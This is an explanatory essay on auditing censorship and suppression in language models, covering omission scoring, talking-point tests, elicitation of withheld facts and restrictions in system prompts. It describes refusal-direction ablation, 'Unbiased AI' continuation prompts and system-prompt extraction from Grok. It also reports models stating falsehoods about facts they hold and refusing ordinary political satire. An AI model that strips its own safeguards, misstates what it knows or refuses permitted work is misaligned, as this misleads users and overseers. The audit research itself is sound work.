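An auditor can check a reasoning model's answer for omissions by comparing it with the model's written reasoning, without another model or a reference. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had it available and left it out.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* uses this method on DeepSeek-R1. In early 2025, the researchers asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. They split each topic into keywords and calculated a relevance score:

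relevance = 100 × (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the reasoning)

Twelve prompts produced an error or a blank. Of the remaining 634 answers, 72 (11.4 per cent) scored zero, meaning that the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. The researchers give the share of valid answers as 11.1 per cent, but that is the share of all 646 topics. Zero scores were more common for specific events than for general themes, and did not occur for technology or the environment.

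None of the 20 control topics, which had nothing to do with China, scored zero either. This is weak evidence, because even if the true rate of zeros were 11.4 per cent, a sample of 20 topics would contain none about 9 per cent of the time. Comparing the full range of scores gives better evidence. The sensitive topics scored significantly lower than the controls for both events (p = 0.001) and themes (p = 0.029).

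A score of zero indicates an answer that is entirely off topic, which is closer to deflection than to omission. Counting keywords is a poor way to detect anything subtler. If the keywords were "internet", "censorship" and "China", the invented answer from earlier would contain two of the three and score 67, although it omits half of the listed facts. A good answer that paraphrased the topic could score lower.

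The researchers also tried to reconstruct the answer R1 should have given by feeding its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the base model. They then compared V3's reply with R1's. Words such as "government", "leader", "data" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's reply, which they interpret as evidence that R1 suppresses discussion of accountability.

At least some of this may have arisen because V3 treated a long passage of reasoning as a text to assess. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which would be natural in feedback on a draft but unnecessary in an answer to the original question. The evidence for propaganda is similarly thin. R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3, and these words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. But the same list includes "influence" and "face",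 which are common in most kinds of writing.

The method also does not detect an omission that affects both the reasoning and the answer. Answers on historical subjects closely matched the reconstructed ones, but about a quarter of those prompts had produced an error, a blank or a zero score. The researchers suggest that the model may have strayed from the topic in both its reasoning and its answer, which would make the two look consistent.

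### Counting official talking points

An auditor may be able to identify slanted claims in an answer without knowing what a complete answer would contain. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, took this approach with DeepSeek's models and reports that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of English responses and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

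CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since testing DeepSeek, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

CAISI defines its score as the average percentage of talking points that the model agrees with when asked a question. A model could therefore score 25 per cent by agreeing with one talking point in four on every question, or by agreeing with all of them on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. An auditor who wants to map restricted subjects needs the scores for each subject, because the average can't distinguish a mild slant on everything from a heavy slant on a few subjects.

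A model can also improve its score by saying less. In the invented example, the claim that censorship protects the public might count as a talking point. Without it, the score would improve to zero, but the answer would still leave out political criticism and prison sentences. Counting talking points can detect one-sided answers that assert the official account, but not those that only leave out the alternatives.

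The choice of talking points needs as much scrutiny as a list of expected facts. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and its test, like Frank's slant score, covers only one party's narratives. That doesn't make its results wrong, and the comparison with American models gives some idea of how often ordinary answers match a talking point by chance.

CAISI's evaluations do not support the claim in a Just Security article that CAISI has found this alignment to be deepening "with every new Chinese model". In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model roughly six months older, and CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it published results on capability and cost but no score for narratives.

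### Paired questions

Another way to avoid defining a complete answer is to change one thing about a question and see how the answer changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025 that roughly do this. Anthropic's test makes the same request from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compares the quality of the two replies. OpenAI's test varies the political slant of questions about the same topic.

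Pairing deals well with brevity, since a model that writes short answers will do so for both sides. But it measures only the difference between the two answers. If a model leaves out 60 per cent of the best arguments on each side of a policy debate, the difference is zero and the model looks even-handed, although both answers are poor. Pairing misses any fact that the model omits from both answers. A test built around the American left and right will also tend to miss restrictions on topics that both sides would discuss in the same way, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square.

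Comparing a model's answers across languages is more useful for that kind of restriction. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes two audits of commercial models in which questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. The result shows that the language of the question affects the answer, but not which answer is closer to the truth or whether both leave out the same facts.

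In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) studied political bias in two languages on both American and Chinese issues. The American issues can therefore serve as a control, as Frank's parallel cases did.

### Is balance the right standard?

The newest tests cover more subjects than the older ones, but their results depend even more on how they define balance. The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, diverted the conversation or refused.

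A balanced answer is a sensible goal when people disagree about values, such as how much autonomy Tibet should have. But when the question is whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989, giving equal space to a denial would be misleading. The "mainstream perception" test in the Chinese standards has the opposite problem, since a one-sided answer can count as accurate.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, measures "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1 instead of measuring balance. Vals AI put hundreds of factual, opinion-based and normative questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages, and varied the information the models had about the user. A response leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that are positive from a Western liberal-democratic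 perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values.

Ozerov states this perspective openly, which makes the score easier to interpret. However, the definition puts facts and values on one scale. The People's Republic holds China's seat at the United Nations, and this is also an official position, so a model that says so would seem to lean towards China even though it is correct. If the score is an average, answers that lean in opposite directions could also cancel out. A model that criticised the government's economic policy and denied the killings of 1989 might end up near zero.

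Ozerov's results still suggest that not every Chinese model follows the official line. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented. One answer proves little about the model as a whole, but it fits Frank's finding that an earlier GLM model gave mostly accurate answers even in Chinese.

An auditor could avoid some of the dispute over balance by scoring facts and viewpoints separately. The auditor would publish the list of facts, with sources for each, so that others could challenge them. For viewpoints, the auditor would record which ones the answer mentions and whether it attributes contested claims to the people who make them. An answer that says "these measures protect the public" instead of "the government says it is protecting the public" presents the government's claim as fact.

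Refusals and deflections should also have their own counts, because an auditor can't tell from a combined figure, such as Aleph Alpha's share of balanced answers, which failures might have a refusal direction.

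## Is the missing information held back, or was it never learned?

If a model describes internet censorship in China without mentioning that people have gone to prison for their posts, there are three possible explanations. The fact may be stored in the model's weights but suppressed in its answer. It may have been missing from the training data. Or most of the training text may have given the official account, which the model now repeats as it would anything else that appeared often in training. The answer could be identical in all three cases, so counting it as an omission doesn't show which explanation is right.

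An auditor can find a suppression mechanism only if the model is withholding something it learned. If the weights hold a fact but the model rarely states it when asked, something in the model must favour a different answer, and disabling that part may lead the model to state the fact. If the model never learned the fact, disabling parts of it won't help. A model trained mostly on the official account doesn't need a suppression mechanism either, because it learned the official answer best and gives it by the same process it uses to name the capital of France.

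### Facts that a model holds but rarely states

Some Chinese open-weight models occasionally answer questions about restricted subjects correctly, which is good evidence that they are withholding information they learned. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, questioned two Qwen3 models about Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans), the Uyghurs and ten other sensitive subjects. The models often made false statements but sometimes answered correctly, which a model that had never learned the facts could do only by guessing.

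To build the test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions. They asked Qwen3-32B each one five times and kept the 100 it answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To compile a list of correct facts, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, kept claims that appeared at least three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash verify them, which gave more than 1,500 facts. They then had Gemini check which of these facts each new answer mentioned, contradicted or left out.

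The selection process scored refusals at 50 out of 100 for accuracy and false answers close to zero, so the test favours questions that Qwen answers falsely over questions it refuses. The results therefore don't show how often Qwen generally makes false statements about China. On the test questions, Qwen3-32B refused 6 per cent of the time, but 37 per cent of its responses contradicted at least one fact.

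The researchers then tried several ways of getting the models to answer truthfully. The table shows the percentage of facts recovered from ten answers to each question. A fact counts as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
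| System prompt asking for the truth | 76.1 | 26.9 | – | – | – |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 42.5 | – | – | – |
| Truthful answers on other subjects placed before the question | 85.9 | 49.7 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 67.2 |
| Plain-text continuation | 85.1 | 60.9 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 80.5 |
| Fine-tuning for honesty on other subjects | 77.3 | 73.2 | – | – | – |

For the plain-text continuation, the researchers left out the chat template and gave the model a short passage to continue, in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. This method and the truthful examples need no access to the weights, so the researchers could also use them on the three larger models.

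None of the methods supplied facts about the restricted subjects, so the correct answers must have come from the weights. A model could take the words "unbiased AI" in the plain-text passage as a hint to report abuses, but it is unlikely to guess specifics like the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters put up in Tiananmen Square, and the fine-tuning data contained no such hint. The continuations were longer than ordinary answers and so had more room for facts, but their length can't explain why false statements also became rarer. The share of DeepSeek-R1's responses that contradicted a fact fell from 38 per cent to 6.

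The row for the refusal direction matters most to an auditor who relies on that direction. In Qwen3-32B, removing the direction brought out about as many facts as any other method. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut refusals from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent, but the share of responses with a false statement rose from 45 to 58 per cent. Some of the former refusals had probably become false answers. Removing the direction may not account for all of the gains, because the edited models were also lightly fine-tuned to repair damage, and Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary chat data can by itself make Qwen more truthful. They expect removing the direction to work much better on questions that a model always refuses, but their test largely avoids those questions.

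The models could also identify many of their own false answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers but attributed them to another model, it flagged 81 per cent of the untruthful ones and 8 per cent of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini did only slightly better, at 90 and 6 per cent. This suggests that Qwen holds information that contradicts its answers, although it might also have detected the style of official statements. The wording of the question matters a great deal. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate, it said yes for 21 per cent of its untruthful answers and 52 per cent of its truthful ones.

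### A model whose training data lacked the subject

A developer can keep a model from learning about a subject by filtering the training data, that is, removing documents about the subject before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of filtering by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

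The stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version used a second classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, so an auditor who ran only those tests wouldn't notice the missing information.

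The standard test offers four possible answers to each question, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still score 46 per cent by always picking the longest one, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that doesn't show the choices and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

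O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on an unwanted subject. Before any tampering, both methods kept scores low. They differed under two further tests:

- **Unrelated fine-tuning.** After further training on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with the subject, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered the knowledge. The filtered models didn't.
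- **A document in the prompt.** When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. The circuit-broken models still tended to fail.

An auditor could use two tests to tell whether a model is withholding facts or never learned them. If the model recovers facts after training on something unrelated, it must have already known them. If it can't recall a fact but readily uses a document that states it, it more likely never learned the fact.

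The tests can't show why the documents were absent from the training data. A model would score just as badly if few documents on the subject had ever existed. O'Brien and colleagues knew the reason because they had removed the documents themselves, and they had an unfiltered model for comparison. An outside auditor usually has neither advantage. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed or how much.

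The gap may also have existed before the developer collected any data. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left little Chinese text about subjects such as collective protests. A company that collected every Chinese web page it could find would still have little about them. However, a historical event might be harder to filter out than technical biology, because the event also appears in biographies, novels and foreign newspapers.

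### When most of the text gives one account

Censorship removes some accounts of events, and state media publish many copies of the official one. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six linked studies of the effect. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web text.

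About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

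The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles to see whether such text changes a model's answers. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. Other state-controlled news about similar events had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

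Nobody had trained this model to avoid a subject or follow a content policy, but an auditor who saw only its answers could easily conclude that someone had. The original knowledge may well have remained in the weights, since the effect was strongest in Chinese and Llama 2 had been trained mostly on English. If so, a good elicitation method would bring it out, and the model would appear to be withholding it.

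The size of state media's effect on commercial models is less certain. Given the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, the commercial models tested completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them word for word, so they had probably seen the text. The larger models also showed a bigger difference between languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 69 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to answer more favourably about governments with less press freedom when questioned in the local language. The researchers acknowledge that each result could have another cause and that they can't observe a commercial model trained without such media. Together, the studies are good evidence that state media influence models, but they don't measure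 the size of the effect in any one product.

Someone other than the developer may also skew the training data deliberately. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a web archive many developers draw on, contains material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly an attempt to influence language models.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the effects of training data from those of policy. They reasoned that if Chinese-language text were the main cause of refusals, each model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between models from Chinese developers and models from other developers. Chinese models also refused less on less sensitive questions. This second comparison would be weaker evidence about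 missing facts, because state censorship leaves the largest gaps on the most sensitive subjects, so a model that simply lacked the facts would also do better on less sensitive ones.

### Refusals that nobody may have chosen

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of treating a refusal as the developer's decision when the model picked it up some other way. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests how this might happen. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five places that enforce laws against political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14 per cent of requests about five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

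Eight of the ten models come from American companies and two from DeepSeek. The American companies have no evident reason to protect the king of Thailand. An external filter is also an unlikely cause, because the Board switched off the cloud providers' filters and received no moderation errors. It sent every request in English from Australia, so the models weren't adapting to a user in a restrictive country. The Board counted dodges as refusals, including limericks that contained no criticism.

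The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, and lists biases in the training data, interactions between training methods, and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Text about Thailand often mentions that insulting the king is a crime, and a model might learn to associate the country with that law. Most of the companies also tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained on such a general rule might apply it to Thai law even if no one had considered Thailand. Concern for protesters' safety is another possible cause, since models often cited the legal and physical risks when they advised against protesting in restrictive countries.

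The models' own explanations don't settle whether the information is held back or was never learned. Some models' answers described a general rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude was one model that treated leaders differently in this way.

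Restrictions might also pass from one model to another. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen on DeepSeek's answers to ordinary chat questions made it less truthful about the restricted subjects, while fine-tuning it on the standard answers to the same questions made it more truthful. But a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output made far fewer false statements than R1, so the restrictions pass on only partly, if at all.

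In any of these cases, an auditor might find a real refusal direction. This would show that the model restricts the subject, but not that the developer had decided it should.

### How to tell the three states apart

An auditor with the downloaded weights could combine these tests as follows, using no system prompt.

1. List specific facts that are hard to guess, and pair them with equally obscure facts about an unrestricted subject.
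2. Ask about each fact many times, in at least two languages.
3. Repeat the questions with methods that contain nothing about the subject, such as truthful examples, plain-text continuation and unrelated fine-tuning.
4. Give the model a document that states the fact, and ask about its contents.
5. If the developer has released the base model, from before post-training, compare its account of the subject with the chat model's.

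The control facts in the first step matter because some methods produce longer answers, which will contain more facts on any subject.

| Result | Likeliest state | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 brings out many more restricted facts than control facts | Withheld | The model learned mostly one account, but also holds a weaker record of another |
| The facts never appear, but the model uses the document correctly | Never learned | The methods failed to overcome the restriction |
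| The facts never appear, and the model ignores or misreports the document | Withheld | The model is too weak to use the document |
| The base and chat models give the same official account, and step 3 changes little | Mostly one account | The developer added official text before post-training |

Failing to find a fact is weak evidence that the model never learned it. If a model states a fact in 5 per cent of its answers, ten answers will all miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 100 answers, the chance of missing it falls below 1 per cent. The result also depends on the method. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a system prompt alone brought out 27 per cent of the facts and fine-tuning brought out 73 per cent, so an auditor who had tried only the prompt might have concluded that a small model knew little.

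The auditor should also judge each fact separately. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20 per cent of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned another 7 per cent. It may not have learned some of these facts, even though it was clearly withholding others on the same subjects.

Invented answers are especially hard to classify. When a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo to Pan and Xu as a Japanese scientist, it might have lacked the correct information or withheld it. An auditor could reverse the question and ask who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. If the model names Liu, it has learned at least part of the information. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because a model can sometimes recall a fact in only one direction.

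Withholding and one-sided training are the hardest to tell apart, because elicitation can bring out a second account in both cases. The most useful check is to compare the chat model with its base model. If the base model readily gives both accounts and the chat model gives only the official one, post-training probably caused the difference. The auditor can't make this comparison if the developer has released only the chat model.

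## What can a system prompt restrict that the weights do not show?

A company that runs an open-weight model usually adds its own system prompt, which can restrict a subject even if the weights contain no restriction on it. An auditor who runs the downloaded model without that prompt may describe the model accurately but miss restrictions in the product people use.

### Instructions placed before the question

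A chat model receives a single sequence of tokens. Before each reply, software arranges the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the user's latest message in the order set by the chat template. By the time the model processes the question, its activations also reflect all the text that came before. If W is the weights, s the system prompt and q the question, the activations are

h = f(W, s, q)

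An operator who edits the system prompt s changes the model's activations and often its reply, but not its weights W. An auditor who runs the model without the operator's prompt gets the same activations whatever the operator wrote. A better refusal direction or probe wouldn't help, because the restriction doesn't affect anything the auditor measures.

Models learn in training to give the system prompt priority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists the usual order of priority as the system prompt, the user's message, the conversation history and then tool output. If a system prompt prohibits sharing project details outside an organisation, the model should ignore an email that asks for them. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to teach this priority. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts in the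 training set to conflict with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following the system prompt when the two conflicted. The model should still help with any part of a request that doesn't conflict.

This training works much better in some models than in others. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions about form, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Each model followed either instruction at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 per cent, in Llama 3.1 8B, to 96 per cent. The effectiveness of a ban in a system prompt could therefore depend heavily on which model a product uses.

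System prompts can also set a general attitude towards risky requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt, such as instructions to refuse unsafe requests or to answer only when the evidence supports it. They separated how well a model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones (d′) from how reluctant it is to refuse at all (c). With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the two refusal rates are

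unsafe requests refused = Φ(d′/2 − c)

safe requests refused = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The average c was 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, typical of the study, switching from a prompt that emphasised answering to one that emphasised refusing would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 per cent, and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 per cent. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′.

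An audit without the product's system prompt might therefore show fairly well which requests the model can tell apart, but give a wrong estimate of how often the product refuses. The evidence is weaker for leading commercial models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three of them on at most 30 requests each. The prompts in those tests also set broad priorities and did not forbid particular subjects.

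The auditor can read at least one kind of system prompt, the default that some open-weight releases include in the chat template. The software inserts it if the operator supplies none. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 templates, for example, introduce the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. An auditor should check for this text, because a test that appears to have no system prompt may have one. The default may differ from the prompt in the developer's own app. Some templates have no separate place for system instructions. Gemma 3's template adds them to the user's message, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest this could explain why the model gave those instructions no special authority.

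### Changes to Grok's prompt in 2025

The best-documented political restrictions in a system prompt come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One user discovered this by asking Grok to print the instructions it followed when choosing sources (Jackson, 2025, *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”*). Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking for approval. xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

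The instruction restricted which sources Grok could use, but Grok could still answer a question about misinformation, and a user might assume that it had searched widely. The weights could have contained plenty of information about accusations against Musk and Trump, and auditing the weights would not have revealed the instruction.

Windows Central reports that Babuschkin defended xAI's openness, saying the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. But The Decoder (2025) reports that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin described this instruction as a precaution against Grok accidentally including the text in its replies.

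For several hours on 14 May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Unlike the February instruction, which kept sources out of replies, this change forced a subject into them, but both took effect without retraining.

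xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reports. It also promised safeguards to stop employees changing the prompt without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Only xAI's word supports its account of who made the two changes and why. The wording that users extracted in February is better evidence of what the prompt contained, especially since Babuschkin confirmed it.

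Publishing the prompts did not prevent another episode in July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI had instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of its instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If he is right, reading an instruction may do little to help predict how a model will respond to it.

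### What the prompts of 2026 contain

Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, got the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts and collected them, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post. These more recent prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words. Most of the rules concerned the chatbot's personality or company policy, such as a ban on Claude reproducing even one verse of a song.

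Grok's prompt again restricted sources, but apparently to make its answers more independent. If a user asked for Grok's opinion on a political controversy and the question did not require a search, the prompt told it not to search for or rely on the views of Musk or xAI, or on its own earlier replies. According to in.gr, xAI had faced complaints that Grok often based its answers on Musk's posts. A rule about sources can therefore limit an owner's influence as well as protect the owner.

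OpenAI instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. cdr.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů. Interní pravidla OpenAI zní jako pořádná satira* reports that the ban appeared twice in the instructions for the newest model but not in those for older models in the same published file. Users had complained that OpenAI's models brought up goblins in unrelated conversations, and Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, said the rule was a practical remedy. The prompt suppressed a behaviour that came from the weights, so someone who ran the same weights without the prompt would presumably see more mentions of goblins.

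in.gr says that AI companies do not publish their system prompts, but that is too broad. xAI promised to publish Grok's, and OpenAI's instructions for Codex are public. Anthropic began publishing the main prompts for its Claude apps in 2024. These disclosures are not necessarily complete. Greenbot's *Grok’s secret “crazy conspiracist” persona revealed in internal AI prompts* reports that in August 2025, three months after xAI's promise, researchers found prompts for several Grok personas exposed on its website. One instructed Grok to play a believer in a secret global cabal. A company can publish the main prompt and leave out the text for personas, tools or particular groups of users.

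### One model under three prompts

Suppose a company that hires out electric scooters builds a customer assistant on an open-weight model. A customer asks, "Are hired scooters safe, and which company's are safest?" The company tries three setups with the same weights. The first has no system prompt. In the second, the system prompt is "Do not discuss competitors". In the third, it is "Present both sides of scooter safety only from these sources", followed by two reports that the company commissioned, neither of which covers hospital admissions.

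| System prompt | Likely reply | Activations if the auditor leaves the prompt out | Activations if the auditor includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Summarises the evidence on injuries and compares companies as far as the model can | Those of an ordinary answer | The same, as there is no prompt to include |
| "Do not discuss competitors" | Describes the company's own scooters and either declines to compare them or skips the comparison | Identical to the first row | Different, with a higher projection onto the refusal direction if the model declines, but perhaps not if it skips the comparison |
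| "Present both sides… only from these sources" | Gives arguments for and against, but leaves out hospital admissions | Identical to the first row | Different, but probably with no higher projection onto the refusal direction, because the model answers |

An auditor who has the system prompt could look for its effect by subtracting the model's activations without the prompt from its activations with it. But any extra text changes the activations, so a better baseline would be a harmless instruction of the same form, such as "Do not discuss gardening".

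An auditor who has the prompt can read that it bans competitors. The activations are more useful for checking whether the model will obey. In Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the reply began, and the best probe predicted whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user with 97 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted and how they were worded reached 80 per cent, so the activations added 17 percentage points. Activation steering raised obedience to the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent on four of the conflicts. The researchers leave open whether these results carry over from rules about form to rules about meaning or safety.

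The rule about sources is harder to assess because its wording looks fair. The customer gets both sides, but the two chosen reports omit the same evidence. The auditor has to read the reports and compare them with others to notice this. If the sources come from a live search, whoever selects the results determines what the answer can contain. Restrictions on sources and on opinions are both nearly as old as commercial chatbots. Rickard's *A List of Leaked System Prompts* reproduces a 2022 prompt from the search company Perplexity that restricted answers to the search results provided, and a 2023 prompt for Snapchat's My AI that prohibited negative opinions on politics and religion.

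### Does an instructed refusal use the same direction?

Even if the auditor includes the prompt and the model refuses, the refusal direction may not capture the prompt's full effect. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They computed directions from harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, then removed those directions while the models ran. Removing a single direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, even when the models were also told to refuse them. But when the models were told to refuse everything, the directions did not fully account for refusals of harmless questions, such as one about nuclear fusion.

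Wang and colleagues also computed directions from replies in which a model refused or answered the same harmless question. Even five of these directions together did not reliably control instructed refusals. This may be partly due to the method, since they took these directions from whole replies and the others from prompts alone. The first comparison avoids this problem by applying the same directions to both kinds of refusal, and it suggests that instructed refusals overlap with safety refusals but also depend on something else.

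The auditor can also find a direction for harm instead of refusal by including a prompt that makes the model refuse every request. Suppose the model's activation on each request is two numbers, the first tracking refusal and the second tracking harm. Without the prompt, harmful requests average (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 2). If the prompt makes the model refuse the harmless requests too, their average moves to (4, 1). The difference becomes (0, 2) because the refusal part cancels out.

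In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind on six models. They computed directions with and without a system prompt that forced complete refusal, then tested them with the prompt removed. In Qwen2.5 72B, ablating the direction computed without the prompt led to unsafe replies to 89 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 17 per cent for the direction computed with it. But in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the direction computed with the prompt led to more unsafe replies, 84 per cent compared with 63. Cancellation therefore can't be the whole explanation, and an auditor could not assume that either procedure would work on a new model.

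A more direct test would measure how far a prompt moves the activations along the refusal direction, then undo only that movement. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Giving the models a response protocol written with clinicians reduced refusals. The researchers estimated how much, on average, the protocol lowered the activations' projection onto the refusal direction. They then applied the same drop without the protocol, and reversed it with the protocol in place. If refusals fall in the first case and rise in the second, the direction carries at least part of the protocol's effect.

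An auditor could use the same design to test the instruction "Do not discuss competitors" or a ban on questions about Tiananmen, but no published experiment appears to have done so. The existing studies use prompts that require general refusal, set rules about form, or guide replies to distress, so it is still unknown how a model internally carries out a ban on one subject.

### Easier to disclose than a trained habit

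The weights don't show an operator's system prompt, but a prompt is in some ways the easiest restriction to hold a company accountable for, because the company can publish the exact text. It has no such text to publish for a trained habit, and may not know the habit exists. It can also remove an instruction from a prompt, as xAI did in February 2025, without spending the time and money to retrain the model.

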